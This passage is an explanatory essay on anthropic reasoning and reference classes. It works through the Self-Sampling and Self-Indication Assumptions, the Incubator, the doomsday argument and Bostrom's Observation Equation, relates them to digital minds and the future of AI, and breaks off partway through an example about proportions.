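# Reference classes and self-locating probability in arguments about the future of AI

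## How facts about ourselves become evidence about the future of AI

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions about the world from facts about ourselves, such as that we exist, that we are human, and that we live at a certain point in history. Philosophers and cosmologists use it when the evidence depends on someone existing to observe it. It matters to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the long-term future of civilization. Much of that field assumes that we live very early in the history of a civilization that may one day fill its part of the universe with life. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that anthropic principles and simulation arguments challenge this assumption.

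Several such arguments bear on AI. In the doomsday argument, our early place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will die out soon. In the simulation argument, the number of simulated people that advanced civilizations might create affects how likely we are to be simulated ourselves. Some writers infer from the evolution of intelligence on Earth that engineers can produce it too, although nobody would be here to draw the inference if evolution had failed. Others see no sign of alien civilizations and conclude that a catastrophe probably lies ahead of any species at our stage. Finally, the fact that we are human rather than digital can look like evidence against a future with vast numbers of digital minds (conscious minds running on computers, if such minds are possible).

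In each case, the reasoner counts themselves as one member of a larger set of observers. Critics reply that the choice of set is arbitrary, and judging that reply requires a little probability theory.

### Credence and self-locating belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Credences should change with evidence according to Bayes' rule. The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other.

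In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an urn that holds either a single ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100, depending on a fair coin toss. You draw a ball at random and find that it is number 1. Drawing number 1 was certain if the urn held one ball, and had a probability of 1/100 if it held a hundred. The Bayes factor is therefore 100, so even odds become 100 to 1 in favor of the single ball, and your credence in it rises from 1/2 to 100/101.

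Reasoning from a sample gets harder when you are the sample. Most beliefs are about what the world is like, but a self-locating belief is about who, where or when you are. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with it. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed what he was doing only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which of the two he is.

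Ordinary Bayesian updating works badly for self-locating beliefs. It never lowers a credence that has reached certainty, but someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should no longer be certain of that at noon. Philosophers have proposed several amended rules.

People can be unsure when they exist as well as who they are, so many writers count observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole lives. Bostrom's chapter *Observation Selection Theory* describes a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any moment, his credence that he is in the first room should be 2/3, since two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. Bostrom also suggests that a mind would have more observer-moments per second on a faster computer than on a slower one, so the choice between counting lives and counting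 observer-moments matters for digital minds.

### The Incubator

To use a self-locating fact as evidence, we need its probability under each hypothesis. In the urn example, those probabilities came from the random draw. You were not randomly drawn from anything, so we need a principle to assign the probabilities, and there are two competing principles for doing so.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of a set of actual observers, or observer-moments, called your reference class. Suppose you are one of a hundred prisoners in separate cells, ninety of which are blue on the outside and ten red. By SSA, your credence that your cell is blue should be 90%. Bostrom stresses that this doesn't require a physical process that randomly assigned you to your place. SSA is a rule for setting credences, and it applies even if the prisoners have been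 in their cells since the beginning of the universe.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them who could be you. Both principles give the same answer in the prisoner example because the number of prisoners is fixed. The number of observers varies in Bostrom's Incubator case, from the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*.

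In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands heads, the machine creates two people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see their room number yet. You find yourself in one of the rooms. How did the coin land?

On SSA, you start with a credence of 1/2 in each outcome. Both outcomes produce at least one observer, so your existence favours neither. Then you learn that you are in Room 1. This was certain given tails but had probability 1/2 given heads, because SSA treats you as randomly selected from the two people. The Bayes factor is 2 in favour of tails, so your credence in tails rises to 2/3.

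On SIA, the odds are 2 to 1 for heads before you know your room, because heads contains two people who could be you and tails contains one. Learning that you are in Room 1 favours tails by a factor of 2, so the odds become even.

| | Room unknown | You are in Room 1 | You are in Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | heads 1/3, tails 2/3 | heads 1, tails 0 |
| SIA | heads 2/3, tails 1/3 | heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | heads 1, tails 0 |

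Both rows have uncomfortable implications. Under SSA, you can learn about a fair coin from your own room number. Under SIA, you favour heads before you have looked at anything. These effects grow with the population. If heads fills a hundred rooms, a person in Room 1 who follows SSA ends with a credence of 100/101 in tails, just as with the urn. A follower of SIA ends at 1/2, but only after starting at 100/101 in heads. If we replace the hundred people with the trillions who might live in a spacefaring future, the same reasoning leads to a very large claim about human prospects.

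Carlsmith writes the two rules in a form that shows how they differ. Let n be the number of observer-moments in a world that have the same evidence as you, and r the number in your reference class. SIA multiplies your prior credence in each world by n, SSA multiplies it by n/r, and both then rescale the results to add up to 1. If each person counts as one observer-moment, then for someone who knows they are in Room 1, heads has n = 1 and r = 2, while tails has n = 1 and r = 1. Applying the rules to these numbers gives the values in the table.

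### Why critics call the ensemble arbitrary

An argument's ensemble is the set of possible worlds it considers, together with the observers in each and the weights given to them. The objection that an ensemble is arbitrary can be about which beings count, how to weight worlds of different sizes, or how to compare infinite populations.

On SSA, what you should infer from being in Room 1 depends on who counts as a member of the reference class. If the machine puts a person in Room 2 on heads, learning that you are in Room 1 lowers your credence in heads to 1/3. If it puts a rock there instead, your credence stays at 1/2, because you could not have found yourself being a rock. Bostrom leaves open cases such as a gifted chimpanzee in Room 2, and his list of borderline observers includes Neanderthals, people who do not know about the experiment, superintelligent computers and posthumans. The class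 can also shrink while the occupants stay the same. Bostrom's later chapter allows observer-moments in which people know their situation to form a separate class from those in which they do not, and this moves the 1/3 back to 1/2.

SIA avoids this part of the problem because r does not appear in its formula. The essay *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* explains why by treating SIA as an addition to SSA. Someone whose definition of "observer" doubles the count in some world will give that world double weight, but will also find it half as likely that a random observer there has their evidence, so the two effects cancel.

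The choice of reference class does not always affect the answer SSA gives. If ten of the ninety blue cells hold polar bears, a human prisoner's credence in being in a blue cell is 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers. The choice matters only when the rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as they do in most arguments about the future of AI.

SSA and SIA disagree about how to weight large and small worlds. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes the dilemma this creates for an astronomer. If a universe with twice as many civilizations deserves twice the credence, we can be certain without making any observations that the universe is infinite, provided an infinite universe is possible. If it does not, suppose two theories are equally likely on physical grounds, but one predicts a single civilization of two-legged creatures and the other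 predicts that civilization plus a trillion civilizations of nine-legged ones. Looking down at our two legs then gives us a Bayes factor of about a trillion for the first theory, assuming civilizations of equal size. Both results seem absurd, but we still have to choose a weighting.

Infinite populations make things worse. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, notes that the most favoured cosmological theories imply an infinite world with infinitely many planets. Both n and r can then be infinite, and n/r has no definite value. Suppose infinitely many people live in blue rooms and infinitely many in red. If we list them alternately, half of any long stretch of the list is blue, but if we list nine blue for every red, the share is 90%, although the people are the same. Getting an answer requires a measure, a rule that assigns relative weights to kinds of observer when there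 are infinitely many of each. SIA does not avoid this problem, since it needs n.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that a correct choice exists when the uncertainty is among observers who share one world and have identical experiences. Adlam argues that equal credences work well for dice and dropped needles when they match symmetries of the process that produces the outcome, and experiment can show that they fail for a weighted die. But on this account no process places you in one body rather than another, so no symmetry could make equal credences correct, and assigning credence in proportion to each observer's mass would be just as justified. In the Incubator, let q be your credence, given heads, that your room is Room 1. If you start from even odds on the coin, then on learning that you are in Room 1 your credence in heads becomes q/(1 + q). This equals 1/3 when q is 1/2,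 but if rationality does not determine q, the answer can fall anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) are far more hopeful. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, they argue that substantive conclusions do not depend on the reference class, provided it is large enough for the question. Their example is a woman born in Wales who knows no population figures. She can treat herself as a random member of Wales and the United States together, or of the United Kingdom and North America together. The formulas look different, but her conclusions agree once she rewrites the populations as nested proportions. The result holds for proportions, but it helps less with a chimpanzee in Room 2. Counting the chimpanzee still moves the credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, and it is unclear whether a question about a coin needs a class large enough to include chimpanzees.

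### What it takes to survive the objection

An argument holds up if its conclusion follows under every defensible choice of ensemble, or if the choice that yields the conclusion has independent support. For the person in Room 1, "Heads is no more likely than tails" holds under SSA with a wide or a narrow class, under SIA, and for every value of q given above. "Tails is twice as likely as heads" requires SSA, equal shares and a class that includes the person in Room 2. Anyone who asserts it needs a reason for each of these assumptions other than that the conclusion seems right.

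Bostrom offers such a reason for the prisoners. If they all hold the same credence that their cell is blue, 90% is the only value at which no bookmaker can guarantee that they lose money as a group. Adlam replies that such betting arguments only reflect whose winnings one cares about. This is a reasonable objection, but prisoners who share their winnings still have a good reason to bet at 90%.

Some of the suspicion of reference classes comes from confusion with the term's use in forecasting, where it means a set of similar past cases whose record supplies a starting probability. Aaronson gives the example of deciding whether to get tested for a genetic disease by looking up how common it is among people of your race and sex. As Aaronson points out, you are not any of those people either, which raises the question of why the class may include them but exclude dolphins or sentient AIs. One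 answer is that doctors have records for the medical class and can check which grouping predicts best. The size of that class also does not depend on whether you are ill. The class in an anthropic argument, by contrast, may include people who will exist only if the hypothesis being tested is true, and there are no records of them.

The first step in testing an argument of this kind is to write out every assumption, which is easiest to practise on the doomsday argument. The next steps are to change which observers count, then the self-location principle, and then, if the population may be infinite, the measure. The last check is whether the conclusion undermines its own evidence. For example, people whose physics implies that they are probably Boltzmann brains, short-lived observers that form by random fluctuations of matter and have false memories, no longer have reason to trust that physics.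 We can apply these checks first to the simulation argument, then to the arguments from human evolution, from the absence of aliens and our own survival, and from our being human. If the principles still disagree, the practical question of how to act remains, and only after answering it can we say which conclusions still hold when the ensemble changes.

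## Writing out every assumption: the doomsday argument as an example

According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989 and became its main defender. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter briefly argues that if we assign comparable people comparable weight, we are unlikely to have come exceptionally early in our civilization's history, so a much larger number of people is unlikely to come after us.

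Leslie compares two possible futures. If humanity is going to colonize the galaxy, you might well be among the first 0.00001% of humans. If it is about to die out, your position among all humans is fairly ordinary. Leslie thinks that, without evidence to the contrary, we should prefer to see our position as ordinary and therefore raise our credence in early extinction.

### The six items

That summary leaves out several premises needed to test the argument. The table gives one way to supply them.

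| Item | Entry for the doomsday argument |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Few: humanity ends early. Many: humanity lasts and spreads. |
| Priors | Few 5%, Many 95% |
| Population under each | Few: 2×10^11 humans in total. Many: 2×10^14. |
| Evidence | Your birth rank (your place in the order of all human births) is about 10^11. |
| Reference class | Every member of *Homo sapiens*, past, present and future |
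| Principle | SSA |

The totals and priors come from Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*. The priors reflect ordinary evidence about dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids, but not birth rank. Bostrom puts our birth rank at about 60 billion, while Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, cites a demographic estimate of 109 billion births so far. Any rank below 200 billion gives the same result, because SSA assigns every rank in a population of N the same probability, 1/N.

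Your rank has a probability of 1/(2×10^11) if Few is true and 1/(2×10^14) if Many is true, so the Bayes factor is 1,000 in favour of Few. The prior odds were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so the new odds are 1,000 to 19. Your credence in Few rises from 5% to 1,000/1,019, or about 98%.

Now we change only the last item, from SSA to SIA. Under SIA, you multiply each hypothesis's prior by its population before you consider your birth rank. This makes the odds of Few 1 to 19,000, a credence of about 0.005%. Your birth rank then favours Few by the same factor of 1,000, which returns the odds to 1 to 19 and your credence to 5%.

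This cancellation is exact for any pair of totals, because SIA multiplies each total's probability by the same number that the birth rank later divides it by. Kopf, Krtous and a co-author set it out in 1994 in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, and Carter, Leslie and Gott all sent them long replies disagreeing. The cancellation shows only that the jump to 98% requires rejecting SIA, and whether SIA is a sensible place to start is a separate dispute.

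Carter may not have had quite this calculation in mind. McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, reconstructs a version in which your final credence in doom always stays within the range of values you thought its true chance might have.

### Gott's confidence interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a different version in 1993. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that the visit came at a random point in the Wall's lifetime. There was then a 50% chance that the visit came in the middle half of that lifetime. If it did, the Wall's remaining life would be between a third and three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years after the visit.

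At 95% confidence, the remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. In *New Scientist*, Gott applied these limits to the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed and concluded that we will probably last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

Gott's version of the argument doesn't state any priors. The physicist Carlton Caves shows how this can go wrong in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). In his example, you walk into a stranger's 50th birthday party, and Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

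The same thing happens with birth ranks. If your rank is r, Gott's rule gives a probability of r/N that the total number of humans will reach N. If r is 10^11, the chance of at least 2×10^14 humans is 1 in 2,000, whatever you know about asteroids or space travel. Someone who follows Leslie and starts with 95% on Many ends with just under 2%, nearly forty times Gott's figure.

Lacki also finds that a random position in history supports many different 95% intervals, which weakens the argument. If it would be strange to live near the beginning or end of history, it would also be strange to live at its exact midpoint. With 109 billion births behind us, we can then be 95% confident that the number still to come is *not* between 98 and 119 billion. This "Noonday" interval is just as valid as Gott's, and it permits an infinite future. Leslie's version avoids the problem because it doesn't treat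 any part of history as special. Its conclusion comes entirely from the 1/N in SSA.

### How a missing assumption shows itself

Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data and still disagree, usually because one has assumed something the other has not. Caves identifies a disagreement of this kind in Gott's argument, and a simplified example shows how it arises.

Suppose half of all border walls last 10 years and half last 100. Ana and Ben come across a wall and learn that it is eight years old. Ana reasons that a visit to a 10-year wall has a 1/10 chance of falling in any given year of the wall's life, while a visit to a 100-year wall has only a 1/100 chance. Her credence that this is a 10-year wall therefore rises to 10/11. Ben points out that both kinds of wall reach the age of eight, so his credence stays at 1/2.

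Ana has assumed that they would arrive while the wall was standing. Travellers who arrive at a random date are ten times as likely to find a 100-year wall standing as a 10-year one, so finding a wall favours the long-lived kind by a factor of ten. Once Ana includes this, she gets 1/2 as well. Caves concludes that learning the age of something rules out shorter lifetimes but does not change the relative odds of the longer ones.

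The disagreement also shows the unstated prior behind Gott's rule. On Ana's original reasoning, the rule follows from a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total duration. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes the equivalent for birth ranks, a prior that gives equal logarithmic intervals of N the same probability. On Ben's reasoning, the rule requires a prior proportional to 1/T². Caves (2008), in a second paper also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, would use the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale.

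It is less clear that Ana's correction applies to birth ranks, because a traveller can arrive before the wall is built, but nobody can look for humanity and find that they themselves don't exist. Adopting SIA in effect applies the correction anyway, while adopting SSA does not. Anyone who thinks the wall example settles the doomsday argument has therefore already chosen between SIA and SSA.

The argument can also leave out a population. In an example from Bostrom's chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, you know that the universe contains a million species of 200 billion individuals each and a million species of 200 trillion each. You don't know which kind humanity is, but your prior that it is one of the small species is 5%. If aliens belong in your reference class, being human is 1,000 times more likely when humanity is one of the large species. Your early birth rank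 favours a small species by the same factor, so the two updates cancel and the probability returns to 5%. If you leave out the aliens, it rises to 98%.

Merely suspecting that aliens exist does not have this effect. If you don't know what proportion of species are small, your early rank is evidence that the proportion is high, which makes it more likely that humanity is small too.

### A class can end without extinction

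The population entries in the table count births, so Few means only that no more than 2×10^11 members of the class will ever exist, for whatever reason. Carter allows for either a catastrophe or a gradual decline in numbers, which would have to start sooner but could last much longer. A commenter on *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011) observes that the prediction is an absence of births, which would be unsurprising if people lived for a very long time and rarely had children.

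The predicted date depends heavily on population size. Bostrom calculates that if 12 billion people live about 80 years each, Gott's rule gives a 75% chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years. If the population were far smaller, the same number of births could take millions of years.

Our descendants might also stop counting as members of the reference class. In Bostrom (1998), *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, the economist Robin Hanson says the argument suggests "change", not necessarily "doom". Bostrom replies that this reading is viable only on some answers to the reference class problem.

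Brewer and colleagues compare *Homo sapiens* with the whole genus *Homo*. They show that one person can run a doomsday argument for each at the same time, using a likelihood of 1/N, where N is the total number in the class. Widening the class to include our extinct relatives changes the result little. If there were, for illustration, 100 billion of them, the Bayes factor would fall from 1,000 to 667 and the credence in Few from 98% to 97%.

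Future relatives matter much more than past ones. Suppose there are three possibilities: *Homo sapiens* goes extinct after 2×10^11 births, a new species of *Homo* with 2×10^14 members replaces it at that point, or *Homo sapiens* continues to 2×10^14 births. The table leaves out past relatives and rounds the results.

| | Prior | SSA, class is *Homo sapiens* | SSA, class is *Homo* | SIA, either class |
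|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 49.6% | 98.1% | 5% |
| Replacement | 5% | 49.6% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Continuation | 90% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 90% |

Under SSA, both classes make it very likely that the total number of *Homo sapiens* will stop at 2×10^11. The narrow class leaves extinction and replacement equally likely, because both outcomes contain the same number of *Homo sapiens*, while the wide class almost rules out replacement.

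The same calculation applies if the successors are AI systems. Replacement by AI ends a human-only class just as extinction does, so someone using that class cannot use their birth rank to tell the two apart. Brewer and colleagues would say that the class must include everyone the question is about. Someone who wants to know whether anything of value will succeed us therefore has to decide whether digital minds belong in the class.

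### Does each class have its own end?

Critics often complain that different reference classes predict different dates for the end of the world. In *Each reference class has its own end*, Alexey Turchin replies that the dates can all be right, because they mark the ends of different things. Mammals have existed for about 200 million years and may last a few hundred million more. Russians have existed for about 1,000 years and may last another thousand. The website LessWrong was 13 years old when Turchin was writing, so it had an even chance of lasting another 13. Leslie had similarly held that we can choose the class to match the kind of descendant whose future interests us.

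This answers part of the objection, because there is nothing troubling about mammals and a website having different life expectancies. But the reply fails when two classes must end together. Bostrom's example uses humanity and the people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that both will die out at exactly the same time, and your prior credence that this will happen before 2100 is 25%.

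For illustration, suppose that survival past 2100 would double the number of humans who ever live, but multiply by thirty the number who ever know about Crick and Watson. If your reference class is all humans, your credence that humanity will end before 2100 rises from 25% to 40%. If your class is people who know about Crick and Watson, your credence rises from 25% to 91%. You can't hold both credences, because they are about the same event. Leslie suggested that suitable priors would prevent a narrow class from producing absurd results, but both calculations here use the same 25% prior.

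Turchin also admits that most mammals could never have made a prediction about the end of their class. This suggests restricting the reference class to minds that can think about the question. Such a class is very new, so the argument implies that it has a short future. Commenters reply that the class might end harmlessly, if people stop believing in this kind of reasoning. Turchin doubts this, because a civilization that lasted billions of years would still produce many occasional believers.

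### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the argument would have misled early humans. A Cro-Magnon who used it would have expected far fewer people than have lived since. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* does the calculation for a rice farmer in China in AD 180, after about 58.3 billion births. Assuming 19.2 million births a year, the farmer would have calculated a 50% chance of doom within 3,030 years, or by about AD 3210, which is still more than a thousand years away.

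Bostrom replies that a good method can mislead a few unlucky people. If everyone guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, 90% of them are right. The critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver imagine a population of 1,000 in which each person guesses that the total is at most twice their own rank. Only 501 are right, barely more than half. But twice their rank is the lowest limit they would bet on at even odds, so about half of them should be right. If they guess at most three times their rank, 667 are right.

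Brewer and colleagues add that any statistical method can be given a misleading sample, although here the people with the misleading samples actually exist. These replies show that the argument is usually right when applied across all of humanity. They will not persuade someone who denies that they should think of themselves as a random member of humanity.

Another objection is that we have much more evidence about our prospects than just our birth rank, and that this other evidence swamps the shift. Leslie's form of the argument includes such evidence in the priors. With the totals in our table, a prior of one in a thousand for Few becomes 50%, and a prior of one in a million becomes 0.1%. Strong evidence can keep the final credence in Few low, but our birth rank still multiplies the odds on Few by 1,000. Considering more than two hypotheses does not remove the shift either. Korb and Oliver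 spread their prior evenly over totals up to 2,048 billion, and Bostrom notes that the expected total still falls by more than 43%, to 562 billion.

It seems that no evidence could be strong enough to overcome the doomsday argument against very large futures. Lacki calculates that the Bayes factor against some of these futures exceeds 10^40. If we saw evidence of a civilization that spanned the galaxy, a hoax would be a better explanation, even if the chance of one were only one in a billion. Lacki takes this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, and it is a serious problem for anyone who applies SSA to a class that includes such populations.

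The remaining objection is that nobody drew us at random. In *Doomsday*, Lampton (2019) denies that we can assume a uniform distribution over ranked people and their ideas. George Sowers compares us to someone who is counting balls out of an urn and is interrupted after the seventh. That person knows only that the urn held at least seven balls. Likewise, Sowers says, we can infer from our birth rank only that at least that many people will have lived.

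SSA needs no physical draw, as with the prisoners in their cells. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers Sowers by asking you to imagine having amnesia about your birth rank. If you then learned that your rank was above 2×10^11, you would know that Many is true. Learning that it is below 2×10^11 must therefore count as evidence for Few, or your earlier credences were inconsistent. Bostrom also points out that "my rank is n" contains more information than "at least n people will have existed", because anyone in your world could truthfully say the second, but only you could truthfully say the first.

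This is a good answer to Sowers, but we have never had that kind of amnesia. In his earlier chapter, Bostrom looks for a realistic situation in which someone knows everything relevant except their birth rank, but finds none. He also argues that we may reasonably narrow the reference class, as in the Incubator, to exclude people in the distant future. The probability of Few then stays at 5%, even under SSA. Bostrom therefore calls the argument inconclusive, and suspects that rationality does not require any one reference class.

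## Choosing which observers to count

Even if rationality does not require any one reference class, some classes are easier to defend than others. The candidates range from observer-moments exactly like yours to every physical object.

The narrowest reference class, which Bostrom calls the minimal class, contains only the observer-moments you could not tell apart from your own. It has a sharp boundary, and membership depends on everything you know, including whether your toe hurts. A slightly wider class adds your peers, meaning everyone who knows the same kinds of fact as you and is still unsure about the same question. If you have just measured a temperature, your peers include people who took the same measurement and got a different reading. Whether their toes hurt doesn't affect membership in this class, because it has no bearing on the question.

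The class of all humans is convenient because demographers can estimate its size and the question is often about humans. But it is hard to see why species should matter when we reason about ourselves. Counting all conscious beings avoids favouring our own species and includes any digital minds, but the boundary of that class is vague. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, asks whether a program that prints one of its own variables, or a pair of mirrors facing each other, counts as an observer. The widest class includes any physical object, so nobody has to define an observer. Brewer and colleagues note that we can learn about rocks in general from one particular rock, whether or not rocks are conscious.

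The Incubator shows how much depends on which observers we count. Suppose you know that you are in Room 1, and that on heads the machine also puts a person, a chimpanzee or a rock in Room 2. The table gives your credence in heads under SSA if we count only what the machine puts in the rooms and assume that chimpanzees are conscious.

| Reference class | Person in Room 2 | Chimpanzee in Room 2 | Rock in Room 2 |
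|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Peers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Humans | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conscious beings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Physical objects | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A person who knows they are in Room 2 can work out that the coin landed heads. They are no longer unsure about the coin, so they are not your peer.

### Adam and Eve: the case against wide classes

Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, imagines Adam and Eve as the first two humans, certain that they will have billions of descendants if Eve has a child. A serpent argues that they need not worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of more than two billion people, and under SSA the probability of being that early is less than one in a billion. If she does not, they are the only people who will ever live, and they were certain to be among the first two. Even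 if medical statistics put the chance of pregnancy at about 1/2, Eve should therefore conclude that the risk is below one in a billion.

In another version, Adam wants a deer without having to hunt for it. He and Eve have a foolproof way to produce a child, and they resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of a deer is normally 1 in 10,000. SSA multiplies the odds by about a billion, which makes them about 100,000 to 1 in favor of a deer. In a third version, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and the couple then resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can then be almost sure that it is, even though the cards were shuffled before they made the resolution.

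Bostrom does not conclude that SSA gives Adam magical powers. An observer outside the reference class would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000. We know many people came after Adam, so we can be confident his plan would have failed. Adam would reason correctly from his own evidence but still be wrong. Even so, *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* calls the advice to the couple "deeply counterintuitive".

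John Leslie objects that Eve's future may not yet be determined, in which case the serpent's reasoning does not apply. Bostrom replies that we can ask what Eve should believe if she knows that her world is deterministic. He accepts that someone willing to accept the serpent's conclusion can keep the wide class. The case therefore does not prove that the wide class is wrong, but it still counts heavily against it. SSA would work well for Eve's billions of descendants, but that gives Eve little reason to use it, because she knows that she is not one of them.

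The absurd result comes from counting Eve's descendants, so the class of humans is already wide enough to produce it. Her peers do not include her descendants, because anyone descended from her knows that she had a child. If she counts only her peers, her credence stays at 1/2.

### Background radiation: the case against the minimal class

Bostrom uses an example from cosmology to show why the minimal class doesn't work for everything. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 kelvin, and a rival theory puts it at 3.1. Astronomers measure 2.7. But in a large enough universe, random fluctuations will produce brains in every possible state, so both theories imply that someone has exactly the experience of measuring 2.7.

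Everyone in your minimal reference class has the same reading as you, so the probability of having it is 1 on both theories. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the measurement does not favor either theory. The same would be true of any other experiment. Assuming that our instruments work does not help, because the fluctuations would also produce a few places where a working instrument correctly reads 2.7.

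Counting your peers solves the problem, because nearly everyone who takes the measurement gets 2.7 if the 2.7 theory is true, but only a tiny fraction do if the 3.1 theory is true. If that fraction were one in a trillion, getting 2.7 would favor the 2.7 theory by a Bayes factor of about a trillion.

Bostrom gives a smaller example in *Observation Selection Theory*. Two theories are equally likely, and on both there are three rooms with one person in each. On the first theory, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You see that your own beard is black. If you count all three people, your credence in the first theory rises to 2/3. If you count only those with black beards, it stays at 1/2, which seems plainly wrong.

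The class needs to be only slightly wider than the minimal one. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* explains that ordinary observers' readings cluster around the true temperature, while deluded observers' readings are scattered. Suppose, for example, that your class includes only people with readings from 2.60 to 2.80, in steps of 0.01. If the 2.7 theory is true, nearly all of them read 2.70. If the 3.1 theory is true, the few people in that range are there by accident and are spread over 21 possible readings, so about 1 in 21 reads 2.70. Even with this narrow class, a reading of 2.70 favors the 2.7 theory by a Bayes factor of about 21.

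Bostrom concludes from this contrast that an inference is more rigorous if it works for a wider range of reference classes. The inference from the background radiation works for almost any class except the minimal one, while the doomsday argument works only if we count people who already know that humanity survived.

### The Observation Equation

Bostrom combines these ideas in a formula that works with any choice of class. In simplified notation, it is:

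P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w)/R

The table explains each term and applies it to someone who knows they are in Room 1 of the Incubator. The reference class in this example contains everyone who knows their room number.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the Incubator |
|---|---|---|
| h | The hypothesis | The coin landed heads |
| e | All your evidence | You are in Room 1, and you know the set-up |
| Σ | Add a term for each possible observer-moment that has evidence e in a world where h is true | One term, for the person in Room 1 on heads |
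| P(w) | The prior probability of that observer-moment's world | 1/2 |
| R | How many observer-moments in that world belong to its reference class | 2 |
| γ | The same sum without the condition that h is true | 1/4 for heads plus 1/2 for tails, or 3/4 |

The credence in heads is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. If the class contains only people who know they are in Room 1, R is 1 in both worlds, γ is 1, and the credence is 1/2. When everyone with your evidence uses the same class, the equation is equivalent to Carlsmith's n/r rule. But Bostrom lets each observer-moment have its own class, and he lets anyone who thinks some observer-moments count for more than others add an extra weight to each term.

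Bostrom argues that you can change classes when you learn your room number without being inconsistent. Before the light comes on, you would say that if you are in Room 1, the probability of tails is 2/3. Ordinary updating does not force you to keep the 2/3 once you see that you are in Room 1, because you have lost information as well as gained it. You no longer know that you are in the dark, and "this observer-moment" now refers to a different moment.

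Changing classes as this reply allows can lose you money. In the dark, you would pay 67 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar on tails, with a refund if you turn out to be in Room 2. Once you see that you are in Room 1, you would sell the ticket for 50 cents. Anyone in Room 1 who makes both trades loses 17 cents however the coin landed. Bostrom claims only that changing classes is permissible, and people who dislike the loss can reasonably refuse to change.

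Bostrom's limits on the reference class leave many choices open. The class must be wider than the minimal one and, for anyone who rejects the serpent's advice, narrower than the class of all observers. Bostrom also holds that irrelevant differences should not put observer-moments in different classes, but he does not define relevance.

Bostrom considers going further by adopting the rule that would make the largest expected fraction of its users right. The astronomers who read 2.7 and those who read 3.1 could all be following one rule, but Eve's descendants are not following hers, because they have no uncertainty about her pregnancy to resolve. This approach would favour something like the class of peers. But it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and working out who is likely to be right requires the credences that the rule was supposed to supply. Bostrom therefore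 leaves the class partly open and compares choosing one to choosing ordinary priors, on which reasonable people can also differ.

### Wales and the United States

Brewer and colleagues think much of this disagreement disappears when we ask about proportions instead of population sizes. Their method, full indexical conditioning (FIC), splits your evidence into two facts, that someone with exactly your memories exists and that you are that observer rather than another. The probability of the evidence is an existence term for the first fact multiplied by a selection term for the second. The paper illustrates the selection term with a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories but cannot predict which of the world's observers will use it.

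In their example, a Welsh woman called Alice knows no population figures. Each Welsh person has some tiny chance, ε, of having exactly Alice's life, including her birthday and the name of her childhood pet. The probability that Alice exists is therefore about ε times the population of Wales. If the reference class is everyone in the two countries, the probability of selecting her is 1 divided by their combined population. We multiply the two probabilities and drop ε, because it is the same on every hypothesis. This leaves the Welsh share of the combined population.

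If Alice starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for this share, f, her credence that Wales is the larger country is 1/2. After she multiplies the prior by f and rescales it, her credence rises to 3/4.

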